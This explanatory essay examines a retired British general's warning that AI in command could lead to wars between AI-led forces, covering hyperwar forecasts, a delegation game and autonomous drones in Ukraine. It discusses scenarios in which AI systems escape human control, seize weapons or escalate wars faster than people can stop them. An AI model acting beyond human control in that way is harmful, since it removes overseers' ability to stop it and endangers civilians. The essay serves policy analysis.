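# Wars between AI-led forces: loss of human control, the law, and the future of generalship

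## What is the warning about wars between AI-led forces?

In 2024 Jonathon Riley, a retired lieutenant-general of the British Army, warned that if artificial intelligence (AI) replaced people in command, the logical outcome would be war between opposing forces led by AI. No such war has happened, and Riley's concern is where the use of AI in headquarters might lead. His brief warning comes at the end of an essay on what makes a good general, in *Ares & Athena #27*, an issue on AI and the art of command published by the Centre for Historical Analysis and Conflict Research (CHACR), the British Army's research centre.

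He writes from experience of command. According to King's College London's *Jonathon Riley*, a profile from his time as a visiting professor there, he commanded on operations in every rank: a battalion in the Bosnian town of Goražde in 1995, a joint task force in Sierra Leone in 2000–2001 and a multinational division in south-eastern Iraq in 2004–2005, before he became deputy commander of NATO's forces in Afghanistan. From 2001 to 2003 he was also responsible for the Higher Command and Staff Course, the senior course at the Staff College. He claims no expertise in computing, and his article cites no work on AI.

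The article's main treatment of AI is one paragraph of five sentences, three moderate ones followed by two that contain the warning. Riley first says that AI may be "the biggest game-changer". As a staff tool, it could greatly increase what a headquarters can do, as long as it does not replace judgement, for instance in recognising a deception an enemy has designed to attract algorithms. Riley would not trust AI with moral or legal judgements, and a general who gave up that responsibility would still answer for the consequences. If people gave way to AI in command, Riley writes, the logical conclusion would be a war between "opposing AI-led forces", fought in what he calls "ungoverned space". If AI then also harnessed the means of war in space, cyberspace and the nuclear domain, and combined them with nanotechnology and biotechnology, the results "can only be guessed at", but the prospect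 "marks the end of generalship as we have understood it".

### The steps of the argument

The two-sentence warning leaves out a lot. With its unstated link added, the argument has six steps, and each raises a question that evidence can help answer.

| Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. A state lets AI replace people in command. | How much of command has AI taken over so far? |
| 2. Its opponent does the same. | Why might both sides hand command to machines? |
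| 3. The two forces fight without human authority. | Would a war between machines be beyond the law? Would keeping humans in the command loop work? |
| 4. AI also gains control of space, cyber and nuclear weapons, and combines them with nanotechnology and biotechnology. | What would AI control of space, cyber and nuclear forces add? Do nanotechnology and biotechnology belong in the warning? |
| 5. Nobody can foresee the results. | Could machine forces escalate a war before people can stop it? |
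| 6. Generalship ends. | Would human generalship come to an end? |

Riley goes straight from AI in command to two AI-led forces facing each other. He calls this step "logical" but never says why the opponent would also put AI in command. One state could automate its command while its enemy kept human generals, and that would be a different war, perhaps a shorter one. To get from one AI-led force to two, Riley needs to assume that a force under human command could not compete with one under machine command, or that governments would believe so.

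In the sentence about nuclear and cyber weapons, "harness" could mean that governments connect AI to the weapons or that AI seizes them against governments' wishes. Connecting AI to weapons is a policy that ministers can debate and, for a time, reverse. A seizure would be a failure of engineering and security, and evidence that governments are delegating more to AI would not show that one was coming.

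Riley's text also allows two readings of what ends generalship. In the first, generalship ends by definition when AI replaces people in command, so the nuclear weapons and nanotechnology make the scenario more frightening but don't strengthen the argument. In the second, it ends only when AI controls everything else as well, so Riley must think that some human generalship could survive beside an AI-led force.

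### What a general does

What would be lost depends on what the job is. Riley describes it in detail in the same article and at greater length in *Generals and Generalship*. A chapter with that title appeared in *Storm Proofing*, a 2025 collection of CHACR essays. StrategyPage's *Book Review* lists Andrew Sharpe, Andrew Stewart and Matthias Strohn as the collection's editors.

Riley begins with the relation between ends, ways and means. A government sets the ends of a war and supplies the means, such as troops, money and equipment. The general works out the ways to achieve those ends with those means. In practice the relation is circular, because a government needs its generals' advice on what its forces can achieve before it sets its aims. In Britain the Chief of Defence Staff has the duty to give that advice, with help from the heads of the individual services and the officer in charge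 of joint operations. In the United States the Joint Chiefs have it. Riley holds that no general should engage in a war he knows he cannot win, and that generals have a right and a duty to object when the means do not match the ends. He thinks British governments gave their generals too little in Afghanistan and especially in Iraq.

Riley says a general's command in the field has three functions: leadership, the control and management of people and resources, and decision making. He warns against confusing it with processing information. Drawing on General Julian Thompson, he says a commander must find out what is going on, tell subordinates what he intends, and keep in touch with his staff so that they can solve problems and shift resources. Riley adds that a modern general must be able to explain himself to his superiors, his own people and the uncommitted. A general may make decisions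 by intuition or by process, and a wise one has his staff check an intuition against time, space, the environment and the available resources, then test it against an imagined enemy in a wargame.

The part of Riley's account most relevant to AI is about responsibility. He writes that command, like sovereignty, is indivisible, and quotes Napoleon, who told the French government in 1796 that one bad general was better than two good ones. A commander's responsibilities also cannot be separated from his authority over resources and his accountability for what others do in his name. Riley cites General John Kiszely's observation that trouble follows whenever these are separated. A general may delegate troops and tasks, but he keeps the ultimate responsibility.

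If command means the authority to direct a force together with responsibility for the result, an AI-led force would separate the two by design. The machine would make the decisions, and responsibility would rest with a person who had not made them, or with nobody. Riley does not draw this inference himself, but it follows from his premises and supports the warning better than anything in the two sentences that state it.

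Generals also work at different levels. Tactics is the fighting of battles and engagements. The operational level is the campaign, in which battles and movements across a theatre of war are arranged to serve a larger purpose. Strategy is the use of armed force to achieve policy aims. Riley ties these levels loosely to rank. A brigadier general commands a brigade in one part of the fight. A major general commands a division, the lowest formation that plans and conducts operations at the same time. A lieutenant general commands a corps, now more an operational formation than a tactical one, and has to run a theatre and manage air, space, maritime, nuclear, cyber, media and legal matters. Above that rank, generals manage the military side of national policy.

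Technology has been pushing the levels together for some time, even without machines in command. Riley expects the spread of war into space and cyberspace to blur them further. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, describe how networks let a distant headquarters watch and therefore direct quite small units. They contrast the German 7th Panzer Division, which had wide freedom to make its own decisions in the invasion of France, with the American 1st Marine Division in Iraq in 2003, whose entire chain of command followed its advance from afar. In Afghanistan, the theatre commander often held the authority to approve targets that a squad or platoon would attack.

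A claim that AI "commands" is therefore incomplete without the level of command. Software that chooses which gun should fire at a tank is doing tactical work, while deciding whether an army should storm a city or go around it is a general's job.

### Loops, weapons and forces

Much of the debate about AI and command is framed in terms of loops, usually the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, divided military decision-making into four repeating phases: observe, orient, decide and act. A commander sees columns moving on a road, infers from what he knows of the enemy that they are heading for a bridge, decides to destroy the bridge, and gives the order. The order changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. A side that completes the loop faster can act before its opponent has made sense of the last move. US Marine Corps doctrine uses the loop to describe the whole process of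 command and control.

Simonetti and Tripodi argue that machines will greatly speed up observing, orienting and acting, but that deciding will still need human judgement and professional experience. Others expect human decision-making to almost disappear, in what John Allen and Amir Husain call "hyperwar".

Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, supplied the usual terms for a person's position in relation to a machine's loop. With a human *in* the loop, the machine performs its function for a while and then stops until a person tells it to continue. With a human *on* the loop, it carries on by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human *out of* the loop, it carries on by itself and no person can intervene.

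These labels apply to functions, so all three can apply to one force at once. On a warship, the air-defence system might fire at incoming missiles unaided, while an officer supervises the drones and the captain makes every decision about where to sail. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) identify the common mistake of treating a whole system as autonomous because some of its functions are.

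The same caution distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them, from AI-led forces, in which AI decides how the whole force fights. Simonetti and Tripodi draw a similar line between autonomous weapons and autonomous warfare. They reason that war is a contest between complex systems with many parts, so fully automating it would take a general AI able to coordinate the many narrower AIs inside those parts. In 2020, they thought it unlikely that anyone would field such an AI in the near future. As an example of existing technology, they cited Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system, which could outdo human operators in some respects but only in its own domain.

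Using autonomous weapons and being led by AI are separate things. Riley's warning would not apply to an army with thousands of autonomous weapons if a human general chose every objective, while an AI-led force might consist largely of human soldiers taking orders from a machine. The number of autonomous weapons is therefore a poor measure of how close we are to the war Riley warns about.

### "Ungoverned space"

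Riley does not define "ungoverned space", but the phrase already had a familiar meaning. In security debates after the attacks of September 2001, officials and scholars used it for territory that a recognised state claims but does not effectively control, such as parts of Somalia or the borderlands between Afghanistan and Pakistan, where insurgents and traffickers could find shelter. Riley served in Iraq and Afghanistan and would have met the phrase often. Critics objected that such places usually had some form of government, because clan elders, militias or smugglers kept a kind of order where the state had no authority.

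Riley's usage drops the territory and keeps the absence of authority. (It has nothing to do with outer space either, though his next sentence happens to mention war there.) Applied to a war between machines, "ungoverned" could mean any of three things:

- *No applicable rule.* No law covers what the forces do.
- *Nobody in control.* No person directs the fighting or is able to stop it.
- *Nobody answerable.* When the forces do wrong, there is no person whom a court or a government could fairly hold to account.

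A war could be ungoverned in one sense but not in another. International humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in armed conflict, might bind both states fully while their machines fought too fast for anyone to intervene. Or a commander might be able to halt his force at any time and still escape blame for a massacre he could not have foreseen.

Riley's text fits the second sense best, as he seems to fear a war that no person controls. He says nothing about gaps in the law. The claim that nobody would be answerable is hard to reconcile with the sentence just before the warning, where he says the general who hands moral and legal judgement to AI remains accountable for what follows.

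### The same fear by other routes

The wording is Riley's, but the fear is older than his article, and others have reached the same fear, or a similar one, from different premises. Michael Klare wrote about it four years earlier in *Robot Generals. Will They Make Better Decisions Than Humans -- Or Worse?* (2020), whose summary describes him as a professor of peace and world security studies at Hampshire College. In the essay, which *The Nation* reprinted in August 2020 as *The Pentagon's Next Project*, Klare predicted that a planned American network of sensors, computers and software might eventually take over most of the functions of generals and their senior staff.

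Klare returned to the subject in July 2023 in *The Future of AI Is War*, published in The Nation, where his warning closely resembles Riley's. He starts with budgets. The US Air Force had asked for $231 million for 2023 to develop a system that would collect data on the enemy and give pilots and ground forces a list of options for attack. The Defense Department wanted $1.4 billion for 2024 for the larger network, Joint All-Domain Command-and-Control (JADC2), which would connect all American combat forces. In an army trial in Arizona in August 2020, sensors tracked a simulated enemy, computers in Washington state processed the data, and fire instructions went back to artillery in Arizona, reportedly within 20 seconds.

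Klare expects JADC2 to link up with the system that controls American nuclear weapons, and he quotes General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who described the two as "intertwined". He assumes that America's adversaries will equip themselves with "robot generals" too. Future wars would then set one group of AI systems against another, both with links to nuclear weapons, and the results would be "entirely unpredictable". He imagines a clash near Taiwan in which JADC2 orders the bombardment of bases in China, China strikes back, and JADC2 answers with tactical nuclear weapons. He thinks both sides' systems would be prone to error and might even "hallucinate" an attack.

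Klare gives a reason to think the opponent would follow and a way the fighting could get out of control, both of which Riley leaves out. But his evidence is weaker than his conclusion requires. The Arizona trial automated the path from sensor to gun, which is tactical work. According to the official description he quotes, JADC2 was to identify targets and recommend weapons to commanders. Russia's National Defense Control Center, which he presents as its counterpart, gives senior officers guidance. The essay gives no example of a machine choosing the course of a campaign, and Klare reports that Pentagon officials themselves thought robot generals were some time away.

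Simonetti and Tripodi worry that political leaders will gain too much control, which is nearly the opposite of the danger in Riley's war. With an all-seeing machine to advise them and few of their own soldiers at risk, leaders may bypass experienced staffs, direct the fighting themselves and start preventive wars "not because they must but because they can". People would still be in charge, but generals would no longer advise and restrain political leaders.

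Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) accepts the forecast and presents it to American planners as a premise. The article argues that in conflicts after 2030, AI will entirely control at least the early and decisive engagements, and any military that insists on keeping humans in the loop, or even on it, will lose. This depends on AI advancing from today's systems, which the article classes as narrow, to artificial general intelligence. The article also concludes that officers will need a deeper understanding of war than before, so it does not predict the end of their profession. If the article is right that militaries insisting on human control will lose, it fills the largest gap in Riley's argument by showing that a government could not keep its generals in command simply by wishing to, because its enemy's choice would affect its own.

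## Why might both sides hand command to machines?

The forecast that armies under human control will lose rests on three pressures. The side that decides more slowly is hit first. A side with more machines than its people can direct cannot use them all. And when an enemy jams the link between a drone and its operator, the drone must decide for itself or do nothing. Each pressure is a good reason to automate some military tasks, but not always those of a general.

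### Speed, scale and jamming

One reason to hand command to machines is speed. According to Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018), a person approving an attack needs enough information in a usable form, then time to understand the display and press the button. A person can manage one such decision but not a dozen in the same second, so human approval works only if the war is slow enough for decisions to be made one at a time. The article concludes that countries relying on human brains risk losing their next war.

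Klare's essay on robot generals, also published by Common Dreams as *Robot Generals* (2020), reports a similar argument about senior headquarters. American strategists reasoned that sensor data was growing exponentially while fighting was speeding up, so that battles that once took days or weeks might take hours or even minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that AI makes war faster, which in turn makes AI more necessary. If so, a war at machine speed could come about without any government wanting one, because each army automates to keep up with the pace set by the last round of automation.

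Both sides might also hand command to machines because a person can direct only a few units at once. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre observes that military squads usually have seven to fourteen people, about as many as a sports team has on the field, and that each level of an army usually combines three to five smaller units. He attributes both figures to the limits of human cognition. The hierarchy from squad to corps exists to work around those limits. If every commander directs four subordinates, it takes six layers and 1,365 commanders to direct about 4,000 drones. Software might coordinate all 4,000 at once, in which case the hierarchy would only slow it down.

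Handing command to machines would allow swarming on a large scale. In a swarm, each element moves independently but adjusts to what the others do, so the group can scatter under fire and converge to attack. Scharre notes that most mass drone attacks are not swarms in this sense, because the drones don't respond to one another. He cites Israel's alleged use of a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021 as the first true case.

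Husain (2021), in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, describes in more detail how a machine might plan. Military planners already use calculators that compare the strength of two forces. Husain would divide the battlefield into a grid of cells, each covering a small area for a short time. Sensors would identify what was in each cell, and the AI would calculate the ratio of strength there, allowing for how far each weapon could reach in the time available. It would then look for the plan that inflicted the most damage with the least movement and loss on its own side, and it could practise by playing against itself millions of times. No human commander could follow thousands of these changing ratios or act on them.

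Husain is surely right about that last point. But in his example he assumes that the sensors correctly report what is in each cell, whereas Riley worried that an enemy would design deceptions for algorithms. He also assumes that the aim is to destroy enemy forces. Simonetti and Tripodi quote US Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation", because somebody must first recognise what the problem is. Husain's grid would not yet help a general who is still deciding whether a city is worth storming.

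Jamming is the most practical of the pressures. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024) says that deadlier weapons force headquarters and units to spread out, which makes them depend on communications that the enemy will disrupt. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions, accepts that autonomy has value where communications fail. A remotely piloted drone is useless if it loses its link just before an attack, but one that can recognise the target may still complete the attack.

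*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recounts how Prussian generals developed what is now known as mission command when nineteenth-century distances and speeds made it impossible to direct a battle from the centre. The commander sets the goal, and subordinates on the spot decide how to achieve it. A drone has no subordinate on board, so software has to make those decisions.

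But jamming cuts off an AI headquarters from its forces just as it cuts off a human one. It is therefore a reason to have many autonomous weapons that can each operate alone, but not to have a machine general direct them all. The argument from speed is also strongest close to the fighting. Only the argument from scale applies directly to the general's own work, because command at the operational level is largely the coordination of many units across a theatre.

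### Forecasts from 2001 onwards

In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, retired US Army lieutenant colonel Thomas K. Adams (2001) writes that war had nearly always taken place in "human space", the part of the world that people can see and hear. Radar began to change this by letting crews fire at an enemy who was only a green smudge on a screen. According to an *Aviation Week* report on the article, which a forum user called I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted, Adams expected weapons to become so fast, small and numerous that people could no longer direct the battle.

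The Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted at the time that technology could equip the warrior but not replace him. Adams replied that the difference between a machine that helps with attack decisions and one that makes them "is a matter of programming". On that view, people still write the program and choose whether to field the weapon, but they lose meaningful influence once fighting begins. Quillette quotes him as saying that robotic weapons were leading to a place "we may not want to go, but probably are unable to avoid".

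Adams said that he was not talking about the remote future, but he was wrong about the timing. He was encouraged by two goals that a Senate committee had set in 2000, neither of which the US military met: a third of American deep-strike aircraft would be unmanned within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen.

John Allen and Amir Husain gave the idea its best-known name in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. Allen is a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan. Husain founded SparkCognition, an AI company that does military work, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast. In the Second World War, "hyperwar" referred to a global conflict with many theatres at once. Husain and Allen use it for war "waged" by machines, distinguished by the speed that comes from automating decisions and the ability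 to take many coordinated actions simultaneously.

Husain and Allen expect people in hyperwar to give "broad, high-level inputs" while machines make plans, carry them out, adapt them and make thousands of individual decisions without further instruction. In a 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, Husain said that AI would shrink the OODA loop "to nothingness", leaving almost no room for a person in most places. But he said that people would still decide whether to start a war, and that pulling the trigger might require a person for the foreseeable future, particularly in small conflicts or in peacetime.

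Hyperwar comes very close to a war between AI-led forces. Riley's general works out the ways to achieve ends that a government sets, and in hyperwar the machines do that. The people who remain have roughly the role that Riley gives to the government. (Ben Zweibelson's *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* goes further and considers battlefields that push out human decision-makers and even operators.)

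*AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), a summary of a talk to American defence officials, also supplies the competitive step that Riley omitted. It warns that if the United States lags in AI, it will decide and adapt more slowly, be surprised more often and hit its targets less accurately, and that its adversaries are already investing heavily. It says that history bears this out but gives no example.

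Chinese officers were having a similar discussion. Chen Hanghui, of the Army Command College of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), foresaw a "singularity" on the battlefield. In a passage that Scharre quotes, Chen expected combat to accelerate until the human brain can no longer cope and "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines".

Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, drew English-speaking readers' attention to this thinking. She reported that only "certain" PLA thinkers anticipated a singularity and that the PLA appeared to have no formal strategy for AI, so Chen's singularity was an officer's speculation, not Chinese doctrine. She also thought that the PLA's technical and command officers probably disagreed. In her view, the PLA probably worried about controlling such systems, though it might prove more willing than the US military to take people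 out of the loop to gain an advantage.

According to Kania's report, the PLA measured itself against the US military and feared that a "generational gap" would open between them. Meanwhile, Americans such as Allen and Husain were urging their own government to hurry because of China. Neither side had shown that a machine could run a campaign, but some people on each side argued that they could not risk letting the other be first to find out whether one could.

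Scharre accepts the direction of these forecasts but doubts their pace. He expects that people would set a swarm's goals, supervise it and perhaps step in to change its behaviour, while AI handled the execution, and that people would give up more authority over time. He draws on the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who first promoted teams of humans and machines and later suggested that people would become shepherds, overseeing machines more expert than themselves. Scharre fears that the shepherds would lose control of the war as a whole. They might still choose whether to start a war, but not how far it escalated or when it ended. Such a war would be "ungoverned" in the sense that nobody controlled it.

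But he thought swarming across entire battlefields was "likely decades away, if at all", and a battlefield singularity unlikely in the near or medium term. Two years later, in an interview 80,000 Hours recorded in October 2025, he still said it might be several decades before war moves too fast for people to manage.

### The delegation game

A simple game-theory example shows how two governments could both hand over command without either wanting the result. Suppose two hostile states each choose whether to keep human approval of their forces' decisions or delegate those decisions to AI. The numbers in the table are invented, with higher numbers being better and State A's listed first.

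| | State B keeps human approval | State B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| State A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State B keeps human approval, State A gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by delegating command to machines, because its faster forces have the advantage. If B delegates, A gets 1 point by keeping human approval and 2 by delegating too. Delegating is one point better for A in either case, so A does not need to know what B will do. The same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore delegate and get 2 points each, although they could have had 3 each if both had kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

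The game so far assumes that machines make no mistakes. Machine error would lower the payoff of any state that delegates by an expected amount, *c*. If B keeps human approval, A then gets 4 − *c* by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 − *c* by delegating and 1 by not delegating. Either way, delegating gains A 1 − *c*. While *c* is below 1, the trap remains, and it is worse than before because both states end up with 2 − *c* instead of 2. Once *c* exceeds 1, keeping human approval is the better choice whatever the opponent does.

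Much of the dispute between Riley's allies and the sceptics is about the size of *c*, which is hard to settle because it depends on both the probability of a blunder and the loss that would follow. Suppose a serious blunder by an AI commander would lose the state 50 points. If the chance of one during a war is 1 per cent, *c* is 0.5 and the state should delegate. If the chance is 3 per cent, *c* is 1.5 and the state should not. Two competent staffs could easily disagree by that much about a system that has never commanded in a war.

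Changing one more number shows why fear matters. Suppose that facing a machine-led enemy with human command is worth 0 instead of 1, and that *c* is 1.5. If B keeps human approval, A gets 3 by doing the same and 2.5 by delegating. If B delegates, A gets 0 by keeping human approval and 0.5 by delegating too. Each state now does best by copying the other. Both could keep human approval and get 3, but A will delegate if it thinks B has more likely than not done so. Under these assumptions, careless talk about the enemy's plans could help bring about the war that Riley describes, and convincing reassurance could help prevent it.

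The game also leaves out harm to others. A machine's error may hurt both states, especially if it sets off the rapid, unintended escalation known as flash war. If each delegation lowers each state's payoff by 0.8, A still prefers to delegate, because it counts only its own loss. When both delegate, each state loses 0.8 twice and ends with 0.4. A government can therefore estimate its own *c* quite accurately and still make a choice that is terrible for the two states together.

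### How large is the cost of error?

Those who think *c* is small point out that people make errors too. People controlled the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Quillette claims that a modern autonomous weapon could have identified the airliner as civilian in 50 milliseconds by querying it electronically. That is an assertion rather than a test result, but the principle is sound. The right value for *c* is the harm from the machine's errors minus the harm from the human errors it avoids, which could be less than zero for some tasks.

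Husain expects machines to keep improving until they clearly outperform humans. He cites a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which an algorithm easily beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, though he acknowledges that people questioned the fairness of the rules. The contest is weak evidence about command because a dogfight has only two aircraft, a clear winner and a simulator in which to practise it millions of times, and a campaign has none of these.

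However, a paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) says that AI could greatly improve warfighting if the Pentagon could accurately predict its effects, but that the Pentagon cannot yet do so. Soldiers make different mistakes, many of which their comrades notice, whereas thousands of machines running the same software may all make the same mistake at once. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security, Scharre accepted that letting machines run the battlefield had clear competitive advantages but thought that losing control could be catastrophic. Enemies would also look for such failures. Even a Quillette article defending combat robots concedes that hackers might turn them against their own side in mid-battle.

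Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who studies how militaries adopt new technology, argues that states value reliability and control as well as speed. A fast weapon is of little use to a commander if it may hit his own troops, ignore an order to stop, or draw his government into a fight it did not choose. If Horowitz is right, military self-interest is part of what limits delegation to machines, and it does so even when generals are no more scrupulous than their rivals. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly presents a legal minimum of human involvement as a way to preserve military effectiveness.

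According to Quillette, however, Horowitz's polling showed in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to support developing autonomous weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were developing them. The polling was about weapons, not command, but a democratic government in an arms race could expect public opposition to soften when it was most tempted to delegate command.

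The advocates of hyperwar do not really deny that *c* exists. Husain told C4ISRNET that victory would depend on finding the right balance between people and machines. He said that too little human control too soon would endanger transparency and safety, while too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy. He and Horowitz disagree about where the balance lies, and neither has wartime data that would settle the question.

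### Is decision speed the limit?

The game gives a whole point to the side that decides faster. Much of the writing on the subject assumes this speed premise. For example, *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) lists as a starting assumption that future command systems will work at speeds and levels of complexity beyond present human abilities.

Faster decisions help only where slow decisions are holding a force up. A division might need ten days to bring forward fuel, ammunition and replacements for an attack, and its staff twelve hours to plan it. An AI that produced the plan instantly would cut the whole cycle from ten and a half days to ten, or by about 5 per cent. It would not speed up lorries, build bridges, train infantry or enlarge factories, and over a long war the factories may matter more than anything a headquarters does. Allen and Husain expect autonomy to simplify logistics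 as well, and it may reduce the number of people needed for supply, but it will not make shells lighter.

Russia and Ukraine have used drones in enormous numbers in their war, and the time between seeing a target and striking it has often fallen to minutes. Yet the front moved slowly between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, and the fighting for the town of Pokrovsk lasted more than a year. The drones were part of the reason. They monitored the roads and fields on both sides of the line, and strikes followed so quickly that vehicles and large groups of soldiers rarely survived long enough to break through. Attackers advanced on foot in twos and threes instead.

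The tempo of war does not have to rise with its lethality. Scharre gives a historical example, although he uses it to argue for new tactics. Infantry attacking a fixed defence in Napoleon's time faced about two shots per man during their advance, and by 1916 they faced about 200. The result was trench warfare, and armies took three and a half years to adapt to it.

The war in Ukraine is an imperfect test of machine command, because people piloted most of the drones and human generals ran both armies. An advocate could argue that the deadlock persists because people are still trying to coordinate too much, and that a true swarm would break it as the tactics of 1918 broke the deadlock in the trenches. Nobody can rule that out. But the war does show that a campaign can be very slow even when its engagements are very fast, so the speed of engagements can't be used to predict the speed of a campaign.

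The US Army has its own reasons for scepticism, which Wright's *Human Machine War* traces to some old propositions: people live on land, armies must be able to seize and hold it, close combat is therefore unavoidable, and no one can guarantee that a war will be short. In a long war, a general usually has time to think. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that tactical systems work under tight time limits, but that at the strategic level the value of AI shifts from speed to finding patterns in political, economic and military information. It also stresses that Boyd gave priority to the orientation phase of the OODA loop; a headquarters that misreads the situation gains nothing by acting sooner.

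Forecasts that human performance will matter much less in combat also have a poor record. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, recalls that analysts were already making them in the 1960s. Designers left the gun off the early F-4 Phantom fighter because they expected missiles to make dogfights obsolete, then added one after experience over Vietnam. Past failures do not refute a new forecast, especially about a technology as different as AI, but they are a reason to ask for more evidence than a trend.

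The case for speed still holds where seconds decide the outcome. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second that appears over the horizon 24 kilometres away will arrive in 80 seconds. At three times that speed, it will arrive in 27. In that time the crew must detect it, decide that it is hostile and hit it, possibly while several more approach from other directions. This is why navies have long used systems such as Phalanx, an automatic gun for the close defence of warships. American Security Project cites Phalanx as an example of a system with a human on the loop.

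In the game, delegating missile defence brings a large gain and usually a small *c*, because the target is distinctive, the area is limited and the ship may sink if the gun does not fire. Still, *c* is not zero. In 2003, American Patriot batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Few navies would conclude from such errors that their sailors should aim by hand.

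In a campaign, however, deciding in seconds gains little because orders take days to carry out, and an error could lose an army or widen a war. Speed still has some value. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* argues that planning must become faster so that commanders can exploit brief openings, and a force that reacts to events of six hours ago will miss most of them. That is a reason to give the staff better software, but not to replace the general, since a person can choose between plans in a few minutes.

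The advocates' best reply is that some engagements decide campaigns. Two fleets might exchange most of their missiles in an afternoon, and neither country could replace the lost ships for years. Slow production would then make the first hour more important. Small Wars Journal's forecast of defeat for human-controlled forces concerns such early, decisive engagements, and is more plausible for a naval war in the Pacific than for a land war in Europe. Even there, automating the ships' defences would not put a machine in command of the fleet.

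## How much of command has AI taken over so far?

As of late 2026, no army is known to have put AI in charge of a campaign, and AI has directed whole forces only in simulations. It has taken over more in weapons than anywhere else, and software often steers a drone through the last seconds of an attack after a pilot has chosen the target. In headquarters, AI finds targets and drafts plans for officers to accept or reject.

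### Drones that finish the attack

Small attack drones do much of the killing in Ukraine. A pilot steers each one using the picture from its camera. The link between them often fails as the drone descends, because hills and trees block the signal and jammers are strongest near the positions they protect. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows the target's shape from one image to the next and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

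The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, found that terminal guidance raises drones' hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). One or two drones can then hit a target that would otherwise take eight or nine, and a guidance module costs $50 to $100. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in the technology.

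In September 2026 Ukraine held its first large trial of such modules against moving targets. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from more than 500 metres away and hit the target without the pilot touching the controls. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026) reports that seven companies had up to three attempts each, and six passed by hitting at least twice. A module that hits only half the time would have an even chance of passing, so a pass is weak evidence that any one product is reliable. Brave1, the state-backed technology cluster that ran the trial with the defence ministry, announced that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since January.

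They rose from a low base. In March 2026 Petraeus and Flanagan, in *The Autonomous Battlefield*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, put the number of drones that could find and strike targets without continuous control in the thousands, among millions that people piloted all the way. (David Petraeus is a retired American general who commanded the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.)

A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon if the pilot has already selected the target. But some drones can now select their own targets, at least within an area a person chose. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, a specialist describes an operator guiding a drone to the right area, after which it searches for a target and identifies it alone if the link has gone. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has a similar ability. CSIS had found no weapon in Ukraine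 that carried out the whole sequence from search to strike independently, and the UNN specialist still expects to need operators in the medium term. He worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might malfunction on the way and threaten civilians or its own side.

### Drones against drones

Every day, Russia attacks Ukraine with Shahed-type drones, which are long-range flying bombs, and Ukraine sends smaller interceptor drones to bring them down. Ukrainian interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, cited in UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*.

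People fly most of these interceptors. SkyFall, one manufacturer, counted thousands of interceptions, only dozens of them with some AI assistance, according to The Public's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat ‘Shaheds’*. In a test against a decoy, described in The Lowdown Blog (2026), the pilot flew the interceptor until the decoy's shape was clear on his screen, then ordered the software to follow it and let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button to attack.

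A newer system leaves the operator less to do. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Next-generation interceptors* (June 2026) that a Brave1 company had automated 95 per cent of the interception cycle and tested the system in combat near Kharkiv. The operator watches the incoming drones, selects one and gives the order to engage. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it, tracks it and attacks. SOFX's *Ukraine Develops AI-Powered Interceptor Drone That Autonomously Downs Shaheds* (2026) adds that the operator can abort the attack at any time.

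The 5 per cent left to humans is not trivial, because it includes choosing the target and ordering the attack. Ukraine intends to automate that part too. In October 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, announced that another new interceptor had shot down two jet-powered drones over Kyiv, and said the goal was for it to detect and intercept such drones without an operator, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Former Defense Minister showcases combat results of new interceptor drone*.

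Air defence is a natural place to start automating, as it was for navies. Airliners have not flown over Ukraine since the 2022 invasion, so an interceptor that hits the wrong target there will usually hit another drone.

### Assaults without infantry

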